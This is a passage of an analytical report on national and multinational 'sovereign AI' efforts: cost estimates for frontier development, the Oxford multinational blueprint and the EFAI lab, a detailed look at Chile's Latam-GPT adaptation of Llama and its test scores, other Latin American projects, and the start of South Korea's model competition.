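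If access failed and the best models were decisive, Leicht thinks the only adequate response would be for a coalition of countries to spend about $500 billion over four years on its own frontier developer. About $275–300 billion of that would go towards roughly 3 million chips and the data centres to house them, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. Another $80 billion would go towards maintaining support among voters and host regions. Leicht does not expect this to happen, partly because the project would need American chips and Washington could refuse to sell them. He also thinks a cheaper model a few months behind the best would be inadequate, because those months would be the ones that mattered.

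That all-or-nothing conclusion is in tension with *Import Imperatives*, where Leicht suggested that European allies might keep a developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback in case of a cut-off. The earlier advice is better for most public services. A hospital that suddenly loses access to its model needs a working replacement, and a year-old model may be good enough. Having a second-best model is nearly as bad as having none only in fields such as cyber defence, where one side's AI works directly against the other's.

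Middle powers could also try cheaper options before spending $500 billion. guywj's *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, proposes that they first use their combined control over parts of the chip industry to demand access to American models. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes turning to China if Washington refuses. That threat might improve the American offer, but carrying it out would leave them with another supplier that could withhold its best models, which Beijing has already discussed doing.

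### If open weights stop

Open-weight models are a strong fallback as long as developers keep releasing them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6–7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If releases stopped, a stored copy would fall further and further behind.

A national training programme would then look much better. By the earlier arithmetic, a programme with a constant budget loses only five or six months a year. If its model was 24 months behind when the releases stopped, it would overtake the stored copy in a little under three years. This is a rough estimate, and it could take longer because engineers could improve the stored copy with further training and the national team would lose the methods it now learns from open developers.

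If developers stopped releasing open models, a government that had waited until then to hire anyone would have to assemble a team before it could train its own. That possibility justifies keeping some people who can run a large training job, even in a country that buys most of its AI. Meanwhile, they could adapt open models, which uses many of the same skills.

### If a useful model costs far less than a leading one

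The cost argument is strongest against a government that wants to build a leading model. It has little force against one that wants a competent model in its own language, because matching last year's performance is getting cheaper, even as frontier models get more expensive to build. A national project can therefore meet its goal while falling further behind the frontier.

Leicht points out, however, that the few million dollars often quoted for training Chinese models such as DeepSeek R1 cover only the final run, and leave out experiments and the AI agents that now do much of a developer's work. A country reproducing the result would have to pay for at least some of these too.

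Suppose a government could train a useful model for $30 million in all. The treasury could afford that, so runaway costs would no longer be an objection. But adapting an open model would cost single-digit millions and usually produce a more capable model. To justify the extra money, the government would need a strong reason to control the original training data or to distrust every available base model.

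## The case for building jointly across countries

Countries that cannot afford a leading model alone could share the cost. In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the fullest version of this proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Its 29 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, claim that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could train frontier models. These are countries that have researchers, data and computing power but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone. The members would need enough chips between them, leading researchers would have to join, and the shared institution would have to hold together.

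The economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so partners can split the bill. Running costs rise with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own use. Ten governments with $500 million a year each, the budget in the earlier example, could pay for 72 percent of a frontier run after three years if costs grew 2.4-fold a year, and just under a quarter if they grew 3.5-fold. But pooling raises the budget only once, while costs keep growing. At the faster rate, a tenfold increase in budget offsets about 22 months of cost growth.

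Abecassis and colleagues compare the partnership with three other ways of getting frontier AI:

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Nearly, but several months behind | No, the supplier can cut off access | Yes, at first |
| Adopt open models | No, more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Back a national champion | Behind, with scattered efforts | Partly | No, each country pays in full |
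| Multinational partnership | Achievable | Yes | Yes, members share the cost |

The comparison favours the partnership because it rates existing options on their actual results and the partnership on its expected results. The Oxford table adapts one from *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) but leaves out the row on publicly funded research consortia, including proposals for a "CERN for AI". *Airbus for AI* judged these uncompetitive because they have the wrong incentives for making products and little access to capital.

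### Whether the members have enough chips

According to the data Abecassis and colleagues used, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing clusters equivalent to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. They therefore relied mainly on planned clusters, especially five EU "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together, the gigafactories would have about a sixth of the 3 million chips that Leicht thinks a serious attempt needs.

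That timetable has slipped, and the EU did not invite bids until July 30, 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the call is for up to seven sites costing €30 billion, but that only about €1 billion was committed.

The Oxford cost projections may also be too low. They start from $480 million, the estimated cost of training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, and assume that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, reaching $6.6 billion in 2028. Building the cluster for that run would cost another $20.6 billion. At the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI now reports, the 2028 run alone would cost about $21 billion. The Oxford researchers warn that the estimates behind their projections are unreliable.

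On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a planned joint non-profit laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines public computing time with private investment. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

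The laboratory will have 100 million chip-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report. That equals about 11,400 chips running all year. If each chip sustained 300 trillion operations a second, near the top of the range estimated earlier for South Korea's A.X K1, a year's allowance would be about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This is some 50 times the training compute of A.X K1 and just above California's threshold for a frontier model. EFAI could therefore train a large model, but that would leave almost no computing time for experiments.

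The first premise holds only if members hand over whole supercomputers and keep paying for new ones. Leicht proposes taking over government machines from the researchers who now use them and renting more, at a cost of about $25 billion, until new clusters are ready.

A partnership could also look for methods that need fewer chips. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier on smaller budgets, and argue that further progress may depend more on new methods than on scale. EFAI is taking a similar approach and plans to study new designs such as "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. Leicht considers such research worth funding but unlikely to succeed, because a company with far more chips and researchers would probably find a better method first. Even if the partnership found one first, it would benefit only if it could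 keep the method secret or use it faster than its rivals.

### Whether the researchers would come

Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues got this figure in October 2025 from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning". They suggest that bridge powers could "call home" a large share of these researchers with high salaries, enough computing power and a mission they believe in.

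The figure is weak evidence of how many would move. It would include a French researcher settled in California, an American working in London, and people from countries that would never join the partnership. Citations also build up over many years and favour people who publish, while frontier developers keep their most valuable methods secret, as the blueprint notes.

Leicht would recruit mainly from American AI labs because their staff would bring recent methods. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and thinks it may soon stop working, as companies increasingly keep knowledge within separate teams. Besides the 150 senior researchers, he budgets for 3,000 technical staff and about seven founders, who would cost $2.5 billion in total.

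A new laboratory also needs AI agents to write code and run experiments. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones, according to Leicht, and other companies may follow. He would spend $3 billion on foreign AI agents in the first 18 months. The partnership would depend on its competitors until it had good agents of its own.

Supporters can reasonably reply that Meta had plenty of money and chips but still struggled to reach the frontier, which Abecassis and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of leading researchers. If researchers matter that much, a respected leader and a public mission could help a great deal by attracting them. This argument would be much more convincing if a few dozen people who had recently trained frontier models agreed to join.

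### CERN, Airbus or an American-led alliance

The most popular precedent is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments founded in 1954 under a binding treaty. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way. The think tank argues that no single European country or company could afford to compete. Its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the proposed AI laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, at no more than five sites, to compete by 2026. The think tank also calls for entrepreneurial leadership, strong security and rules for sharing the benefits.

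The Science|Business essay *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's plans fall far short of the original CERN, which is based on a treaty between governments. A treaty would make it harder for members to leave or cut their contributions, but parliaments would take time to ratify it.

Tan and colleagues prefer Airbus as a model because it had to sell a product. Britain, France, Germany and Spain divided the work of building aircraft, and their governments provided finance and promised orders. An AI equivalent, the "Public AI Company", would combine existing national laboratories and companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. They would share pretraining, computing power and a single commercial service. National branches would adapt the models to local needs and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes.

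The company would start with only four laboratories and would first build demand for existing open models instead of spending $2 billion on a leading one. This is sensible because customers may be as hard to find as chips. In July 2025, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in France, its home country, while ChatGPT had about 80 percent worldwide. The Airbus comparison is less helpful for deciding how to divide the work. One country can build wings while another builds the fuselage, but a training run does not divide as neatly. Countries can more easily share the work of collecting data and of testing and adapting the model.

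Another option is for the United States to lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies, starting with a pilot project and later absorbing the remaining frontier projects. This would largely solve the problem of getting chips, but Washington could still cut members off.

The Oxford proposal combines features of several precedents. A few core sites would bring researchers together, and data centres in different countries would share some of the computing. Members could contribute money, machines, data or people and receive access in proportion. Governments would supervise, and appointed managers would make day-to-day decisions.

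### Keeping members together and moving quickly

The United States could break up a partnership by offering one member a better deal, such as new data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would be reliable members, because they depend on American security guarantees. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely core. He suggests that members contribute most of their share of the money and machines at the start and lose their stake if they leave.

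EFAI's founders are all EU members, which should make it easier to keep them together. But an EU-only group leaves out British and Canadian researchers and the Asian companies that make memory chips. To become a frontier developer, EFAI will need either to get much larger European contributions or to bring in some of these countries.

Slow decisions are an equally serious problem. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (November 30, 2026) reports that an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up. Four to seven of those months will have passed before EFAI starts work. Industry has not moved much faster. Eight companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Siemens, have coordinated their efforts since February 2025. In December 2026 they presented eight projects but had not settled the funding, according to *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology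 gap* (Kitson, 2026).

Governments can act faster in a crisis. Leicht notes that Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months of the 2022 gas shock. He thinks a fully funded project could deploy a frontier model within two years. If EFAI had full funding and started in the second quarter of 2027, it could therefore deploy one by the second quarter of 2029. To move this fast, it would need governments to agree on a budget for several years and then let its managers spend the money without seeking approval from every government.

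### The chips would still be American

Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that getting enough computing power requires, in practice, American chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. Buying from a European manufacturer does not remove this dependence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* that the French state-owned company Bull will build LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer in Finland for the EU and six countries, with chips from the American company AMD. Kitson reports plans for a European chip design centre that would produce its first designs by 2028, but its intended customers are in robotics, defence, aerospace and cars.

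A ban on chip sales would at least work more slowly than a ban on model access. Chips already installed in Europe would keep running, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 at once. A partnership that received its chips before announcing its ambitions would have a few years before the chips became badly outdated.

Members could also threaten to retaliate. Leicht suggests restricting sales of chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. This would give Nvidia, which depends on these supplies, a strong reason to lobby Washington for the partnership. EFAI already includes the Netherlands, where ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is based. But Leicht calls the plan "a highly risky bet", because members would use up their best leverage to protect the project and have little left for negotiating access to American models.

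### One model for many languages

Member countries would want different things from a shared model. Poland might care most about Polish, a car-making country about factory robots, and another about military planning. Supporters reply that members can share the expensive first stage, pretraining, and then each adapt the resulting model. Arab News' *Public AI is the new multilateralism* claims that sharing would let governments move up to 70 percent of their pretraining money to specialised models and practical uses.

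That saving is plausible if the countries would otherwise train similar models. If four countries each planned to spend $100 million but evenly split the cost of one $100 million model instead, each would save 75 percent. If they pooled all $400 million to get closer to the frontier, they would have a better model but no savings to spend on local uses.

Even if members adapt a shared model separately, they must still decide together how much text in each language goes into pretraining and how the model splits words. This is easier when they share a language, as most members of the regional Latam-GPT project do. A European partnership would need to agree on minimum standards for each language before training.

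### Who could use the finished model

Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether to license the model, run it centrally for members or release its weights, which could be the hardest decision they face. Abecassis and colleagues predict that security agencies in frontier countries will oppose the release of powerful open models. If the partnership reached the frontier, its members' own agencies would have the same worries. Some researchers concerned about AI safety oppose building the laboratory at all. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* calls instead for international limits on dangerous AI and an inspection agency.

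One argument for building jointly is that shared control should make access to a model more secure, because countries with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold it. The same disagreements could also delay its release. If one country hosted the only copy, the others would depend on that country much as they now depend on the United States.

The most reliable guarantee of continued access would be for each member to keep a copy of the weights and enough machines to run it, so that a government could still use the model if it fell out with the others. But every additional copy gives thieves another target, so smaller members might have to choose between paying heavily to secure their own copy and relying on a neighbour's.

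### If the model falls short

Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because a partnership that failed to build a frontier-competitive model would still leave its members with trained researchers, better data and more computing power. But they also say only such a model would reduce the dependence they worry about.

A joint model a year behind the frontier would probably trail the best free open-weight models too. The countries that built it might still prefer it for sensitive work because they would know how it was trained and could keep improving it. That would justify a modest shared project, but not the hundreds of billions that Leicht thinks reaching the frontier would cost.

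## Latin America: Latam-GPT, Brazil and the region's other projects

Latam-GPT, the best-known national model in Latin America, combines two of the strategies described so far. Institutions in 15 countries built it together by adapting an American model instead of training one from scratch. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, launched the model on February 10, 2026. "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu," he said, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026).

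### How the project began

CENIA proposed the model in 2023. Chile's science ministry backed it because the national AI policy already favoured models trained on Spanish and Indigenous languages, according to the ministry's handover report to the next government, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*. In April 2025 the ministry and CENIA signed an agreement with CAF, a Latin American development bank, covering the technical work and the model's use in public services.

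The project's supporters say that only about 4 percent of the data used to train large models is in Spanish and 2 percent in Portuguese (TeleSemana, *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure*, 2026). Much of that data comes from Spain and Portugal or has little to do with local life. Omar Florez, who led the pretraining, explains in his slides *Latam GPT* (2026) that Latin American names and dialect words are so rare in ordinary web text that a model learns little about them. CENIA therefore looked in universities, national libraries and parliaments for text that other developers had not collected. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

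Counts of the partners range from 33 to more than 75. According to the ministry, CENIA had signed 41 agreements to share data or technical help, was negotiating 30 more and had seven inactive ones, for a total of 78. The higher counts may therefore include institutions that had not yet contributed anything.

The project started with about $550,000. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, reports that CENIA allocated about $300,000 and CAF committed another $250,000. Neither figure includes the separate computing centre planned at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile.

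### From 18 terabytes to 297 billion tokens

Rivero puts the text collection at more than eight terabytes, from 2.6 million documents. The ministry puts it at 18 terabytes, including public web archives as well as the partners' material. It also says CENIA processed about 4.5 trillion tokens of raw data, which is also about 18 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token.

CENIA then removed duplicates, banned content and poor-quality text, and sorted the rest by language, topic and country. The final training collection has about 297 billion tokens, or one-fifteenth of the raw amount, according to the model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. It includes material from 20 countries.

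Spanish accounted for 46.9 percent of the computing work, English for 28.5 percent, Portuguese for 22.1 percent and computer code for the rest. Indigenous languages do not appear in this breakdown. The collection includes text about Indigenous peoples, but the ministry lists them among the topics with too little material. The model card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages. Latam-GPT therefore does not yet meet the policy's aim of serving Indigenous languages.

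### A Chilean adaptation of Meta's Llama

Descriptions of the model have also varied. Latam-GPT's Hugging Face page described it as "built entirely in the region". The ministry wrote that CENIA had chosen Meta's Llama 3.3 as the basis and was considering sizes of 50 to 70 billion parameters. Launch reports such as IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* described a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1.

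The model card shows that Latam-GPT 1.0 is an adapted version of Llama 3.1 70B. CENIA trained Llama further on its regional collection, then fine-tuned it to follow instructions and hold conversations. The claim that Latam-GPT was made in the region is fair for the data collection and much of the engineering, but Meta produced the original weights, and the early training ran on Amazon's cloud.

The formula for training compute gives the size of CENIA's contribution:

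6 × 70 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta had trained the base model on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training run used about 50 times as much compute as CENIA's.

Florez says the further training took six days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips, which is too short to be right. Each chip would have had to perform about 1,900 trillion operations a second, almost twice the European Commission's peak figure for the closely related H100. At a more realistic 300 trillion, the run would have taken about 38 days. The $360,000 cost Florez gives is more plausible, since it works out to about $3 per chip-hour over 38 days.

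Florez compares this with $1.2 million to train a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, but at the same cost per operation that run would have cost $2.4 million. The resulting model would also probably have been much weaker than Llama, which Meta trained on more than seven times as much text. For a project with $550,000, adapting an existing model was the only realistic way to get one this large.

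### What further training changes

Continued pretraining applies the original pretraining method to new text. This text contains more of the phrases and facts that were rare in Meta's data, so the model should get better at tasks such as naming a Peruvian dish or understanding Chilean slang.

An adapted model keeps the base model's basic design and number of parameters, and usually its way of splitting text into tokens. Most of the information it draws on about mathematics, programming and the rest of the world also still comes from the base model, as do many of its errors and biases. Latam-GPT also remains subject to Meta's licence, which allows commercial use under Meta's conditions. One condition is that the names of adapted models begin with "Llama", so the official name is Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0.

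Training on new text can also make the model lose some of what it already knew. The same weights store many abilities, so adjusting them to predict Latin American court records may make the model worse at physics. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedies are to make smaller adjustments and to mix in text like that used in the original training, which is called "replay". CENIA tried both, and its replay included scientific and technical text. In one result Florez presents, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell from 73 to 63 percent during continued pretraining. It is unclear how much of that loss the released version recovered.

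### What the tests found

CENIA released the weights without any test results. The most detailed evaluation so far is *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* by vgaraujov, a language-model researcher who has published with CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto. It compares Latam-GPT with three other models in Spanish. One is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the assistant that Meta made from the same base model. The other two, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, are about two years newer and less than half the size.

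Two of the tests came from CENIA. CHOCLO has 104,847 machine-generated questions about the region's food, wildlife, places, traditions and public figures. Trueque uses questions that Latin Americans asked a chatbot and that people then reviewed. Its trial version has 500 questions. For both tests, an OpenAI model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. The other tests were Spanish versions of standard ones: MMLU-ProX (academic subjects), MGSM (grade-school mathematics), EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) and HeadQA (medical exam questions).

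| Test | Questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (trial version) | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | invalid | 52.0 |

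EQ-Bench uses its own scale from 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages. Gemma scored 21 percent on HeadQA, lower than guessing would produce, so vgaraujov disregarded the result as a fault in the test.

Latam-GPT came first on CHOCLO, but CENIA's training seems to have added only about two percentage points. Meta's Llama scored 37.6 percent without that training, so most of the lead over Gemma and Qwen was probably there before CENIA started. Larger models can store more obscure facts, and Llama has more than twice as many parameters as either. The regional collection may have supplied knowledge the newer models had never seen, as vgaraujov concludes, but it probably explains only a small part of the lead.

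A two-point gain on more than 100,000 questions is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and the project designed the test itself. Trueque has only 500 questions, so the 2.6-point lead over Llama there could easily be luck. Gemma's lead of almost 13 points on Trueque is too large to be luck, so the newer general model did better than the regional one on questions that people actually asked.

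The losses were larger than the gains. Latam-GPT scored almost 16 points below Llama on MMLU-ProX and 10 points below it on MGSM. vgaraujov suspects forgetting, but could not confirm it without the weights from before fine-tuning. The drop Florez reports is more direct evidence of forgetting. Some of the gap may also come from Meta's better fine-tuning, because the comparison was with Meta's finished assistant, not the base model CENIA started from.

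These are early results from single runs. Gemma and Qwen also had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably lowered their mathematics scores. Even so, a Latin American ministry choosing among these four models for general work would do better with Gemma, which also needs less than half the memory.

*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) presents an independent test of cultural knowledge, with more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia articles about 20 Latin American countries. Sociologists helped select the material. Every model tested did better on similar questions about Spain. The results table has an empty row for Latam-GPT, to be filled in using the official release.

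The tests did include PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish from Chile's Instituto Sistemas Complejos de Ingeniería and the Brazilian company WideLabs. It answered 82.0 percent of the Latin American questions correctly in Spanish, just ahead of OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini at 81.5 percent. Mistral's medium model scored 83.9 percent and its large one 85.4 percent. Mistral's models improved steadily with size, by five to eight points from the smallest to the largest. For this kind of knowledge, a bigger general model seems to help at least as much as regional specialisation.

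### Released, but with few visible users

The weights are public. A hosting company's listing for *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026) dates their publication to May 29, 2026, and CENIA announced the release on June 1. According to the model card, the training collection and a technical report were to follow.

In July, the project's LatamGPT account on Hugging Face showed 891 downloads of the model and about 1,980 of a small tool the team had released for assessing text. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one university can serve thousands of people from a single copy. But Latam-GPT is hard to run. Its weights alone take about 140 gigabytes of chip memory, so a user generally needs several expensive chips or a hosting service.

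CENIA intended the model as a base for other people's applications, not as a public chatbot. The model could reach users through an agreement between CENIA and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO CENIA partner to advance ethical AI in education across Latin America* describes the agreement, which is meant to support education ministries in using the model. It could also reach users through a two-year memorandum between CENIA and Microsoft, announced in October 2026, which provides for case studies in education, health and public services. TeleSemana noted at the time that the project was not yet a finished application for companies or the public.

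People in the region already use other AI products. Microsoft estimates that 24 percent of working-age people in Chile and 20.2 percent in Brazil used AI in the second quarter of 2026. Latam-GPT would have to offer them something those products do not, and a two-point gain on cultural questions is unlikely to be enough.

### After the change of government in Chile

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026, a month after the launch. The new government ordered a 3 percent budget cut, but Science Minister Ximena Lincolao said it would not cut funding for science, according to CNN Chile's *Ministra Lincolao por recorte del 3%*.

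Latam-GPT continued under the new government. CENIA published the model's weights and signed the agreement with Microsoft, which is providing $250,000 in credits until February 2027 for Azure, the cloud service the model already runs on. The credits cover computing and operating costs and are worth nearly half the project's initial budget.

The planned computing centres are a better test of the state's commitment. In April 2025, Chilean authorities chose two supercomputing projects to receive up to $7 million each, with money from a lithium-mining contract. The University of Chile leads one, with CENIA as a partner, and the company Tecnoera leads the other. The winners had to reserve at least 10 percent of their capacity for public bodies. Almost a year later, the handover report said that neither had received any money or started work.

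The Tarapacá centre was further along. Rivero describes it as the first in Latin America able to train large models and reports that the university invested $10 million in it. But the ministry's report still described it in the future tense. The centre is to have 96 H200 chips, and CENIA plans to move its training there gradually.

If each chip ran at 300 trillion operations a second, the Tarapacá machine would take about seven weeks to repeat the further training of Latam-GPT. It would take about 11 months to do the from-scratch run that Florez describes, and 110 years to do a run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model. The centre would make CENIA less dependent on Amazon and Microsoft for adapting models, but it could not train a leading model.

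Rivero's main worry is whether governments will keep paying. In 2009, the South American bloc UNASUR announced a fibre-optic network to reduce the continent's reliance on internet routes through the United States. Members disagreed, money ran short and nobody built it. Latam-GPT is in a better position because its weights have already been released, and others can keep using them even if the partnership breaks up. But its base model dates from 2024, so to keep Latam-GPT up to date, CENIA would need to repeat the adaptation on a newer model and pay for it again.

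### Brazil has most of the region's computing power

Brazil has far more resources for AI than Chile. In July 2024, Brazil's government announced a national AI plan worth about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) through 2028. Most of the money, about 13.8 billion reais, is for innovation in companies rather than national models. Another 5.8 billion is for infrastructure and AI development. The plan included a supercomputer meant to rank among the five most powerful in the world.

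These figures are planned budgets, not money spent, and the available measures of computing power do not yet show such a machine. According to the Latin American AI index, which CENIA produces with the UN's regional economic commission, Brazil has about 92 percent of the region's computing capacity, and the 19 other countries in the index share the rest. Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). By these figures, Germany has about 27 times the capacity of all of Latin America.

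Brazil's publicly supported models are much more modest than its plan. A centre at the Federal University of Goiás worked with Google DeepMind and Brazilian partners on GAIA, which adapts Google's Gemma 3 to Brazilian Portuguese. It has only 4 billion parameters, so it can run on far cheaper machines than Latam-GPT needs. The state government of Piauí is backing another Portuguese-language project, SoberanIA.

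There is little evidence that Brazil needs a specialised model to handle Portuguese. In the test by Karmim and colleagues, Mistral's large model answered 84.3 percent of questions about Brazil correctly in Portuguese, compared with 81.5 percent for PatagonIA. Five of the eight general models did better on these questions in Portuguese than in English. Brazil may still have good reasons to train models, such as developing skills or keeping sensitive records under its own control. But general models already answer questions about the country fairly well, and a national project would have to beat them on a specific task to justify its cost.

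### Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and smaller countries

Mexico's largest announced investment is in hardware. In November 2025, its government presented plans for Coatlicue, a public supercomputer that would cost 6 billion pesos, or about $325 million. That is more than 30 times what the University of Tarapacá invested in its centre. Mexico intends the machine for scientific and government work generally, so it will not necessarily use it to train a national language model.

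Argentina has taken part in Latam-GPT through individual institutions. Intelligent CIO LATAM lists the National University of Córdoba and the Vía Libre Foundation, a digital-rights group, among the project's partners, along with institutions from Colombia, Ecuador, Peru, Mexico and Uruguay. Researchers can therefore take part even when their national government offers little support, but the project gets no dependable income from those countries.

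In Colombia, Semana's *Entrenan una inteligencia artificial para hablar lenguas indígenas* (2026) reported in November on a project to train an AI to speak Indigenous languages. Such work would meet a need that Latam-GPT does not. The case for it is also stronger than for another Spanish-language model, because commercial developers have little reason to serve languages with few speakers. The main difficulty is finding enough text or recorded speech, and a larger computing budget cannot solve that problem.

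Uruguay is planning smaller models. *Centro Nacional de IA busca generar "conocimiento profundo"* (Barrios, 2026) reports that the new national AI centre aims to develop specialised language models for the country and connect universities, government and industry. The centre's executive director compares it to the Institut Pasteur, the French biomedical research organisation. Smaller models suit a country that scores well on skills and institutions but has few chips. Uruguay ranks third in the regional index with 67 points out of 100, behind Chile with 71.4 and Brazil with 68.4.

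The Dominican Republic has been working with Chile and CAF on a preliminary study for a network of supercomputing centres across Latin America and the Caribbean. The study was still under way in March 2026, so nobody had committed to building the network. Paraguay is in a weaker position. Its score of less than 35 points in the regional index puts its AI sector in the early-stage, severely constrained category. Latam-GPT was trained on texts from both countries, so either could use it without paying to train its own model.

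### Why no model in the region is near the frontier

No publicly funded model in Latin America is near the frontier. Latam-GPT trails the much smaller Gemma 4 31B by 37 points on MMLU-ProX, and Gemma is well behind the best models. CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, has said the Latam-GPT project does not seek to compete with other initiatives (Bove, 2026, in *Inteligencia artificial*).

Money is the most obvious obstacle. xAI spent an estimated $480 million on training Grok 4 in 2025, more than 1,300 times the $360,000 for Latam-GPT's further training. Pooling budgets would help, but the region would first need more computing capacity. Latin American countries other than Brazil have very few AI chips, and much of the promised capacity is still at the planning stage. Chile's two supercomputing projects had been waiting almost a year for their funding when Boric's government left office.

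The region would still be short of skilled people even if the chips arrived. Soto says Latin American academics have had few chances to work closely with large models, and compares this to studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. Latam-GPT has given some of them that experience, including seeing a model get worse at one thing as it learned another. Rivero thinks this experience may prove more important than the model itself.

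The text collection could also remain useful longer than the model's weights. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, a second article on the same tests, vgaraujov argues that the region might gain more from curating data that any model can use than from training its own. An application could look up the relevant passage in a local archive and give it to a newer model along with the question. This would avoid forgetting, because the model's weights would not change, and the archive could be reused when a better model came out. It would work only where the application could find the right passage, and CENIA would have to secure the rights to share material that partners provided for training. But it would cost far less than adapting a 70-billion-parameter model every two years.

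## South Korea: a state competition aimed at the frontier

South Korea has much of what the Latin American projects lack. Its big technology companies were training language models before ChatGPT appeared, two of its manufacturers are among the AI industry's most important suppliers, and a boom in chip sales has raised government revenue. Since 2025 the government has run a competition between developers who train models from scratch, and from March 2027 it plans to spend about ten times as much on a separate attempt to get near the frontier.

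### How the competition works

The science ministry launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which Korean headlines shorten to 독파모 ("Dokpamo"), in June 2025. The target was a language model at least 95 percent as good as the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the competition's early steps. Fifteen consortia applied, and ten passed a document review. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to drop one team about every six months, give that team's resources to the remaining teams, and finish with two at the end of 2026.

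For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data that all the teams could use, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. Each team also got about $2 million to buy its own data and could get about $1.4 million more to recruit researchers from abroad. Only Upstage took the recruitment money. Kan and colleagues put the total public budget at about $350 million.

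With a competition, the government doesn't have to guess at the start which developer is best. But in the early rounds, the chips are split among several teams, so each team has fewer to work with and they duplicate effort learning the same lessons.

### January 2026: two teams out instead of one

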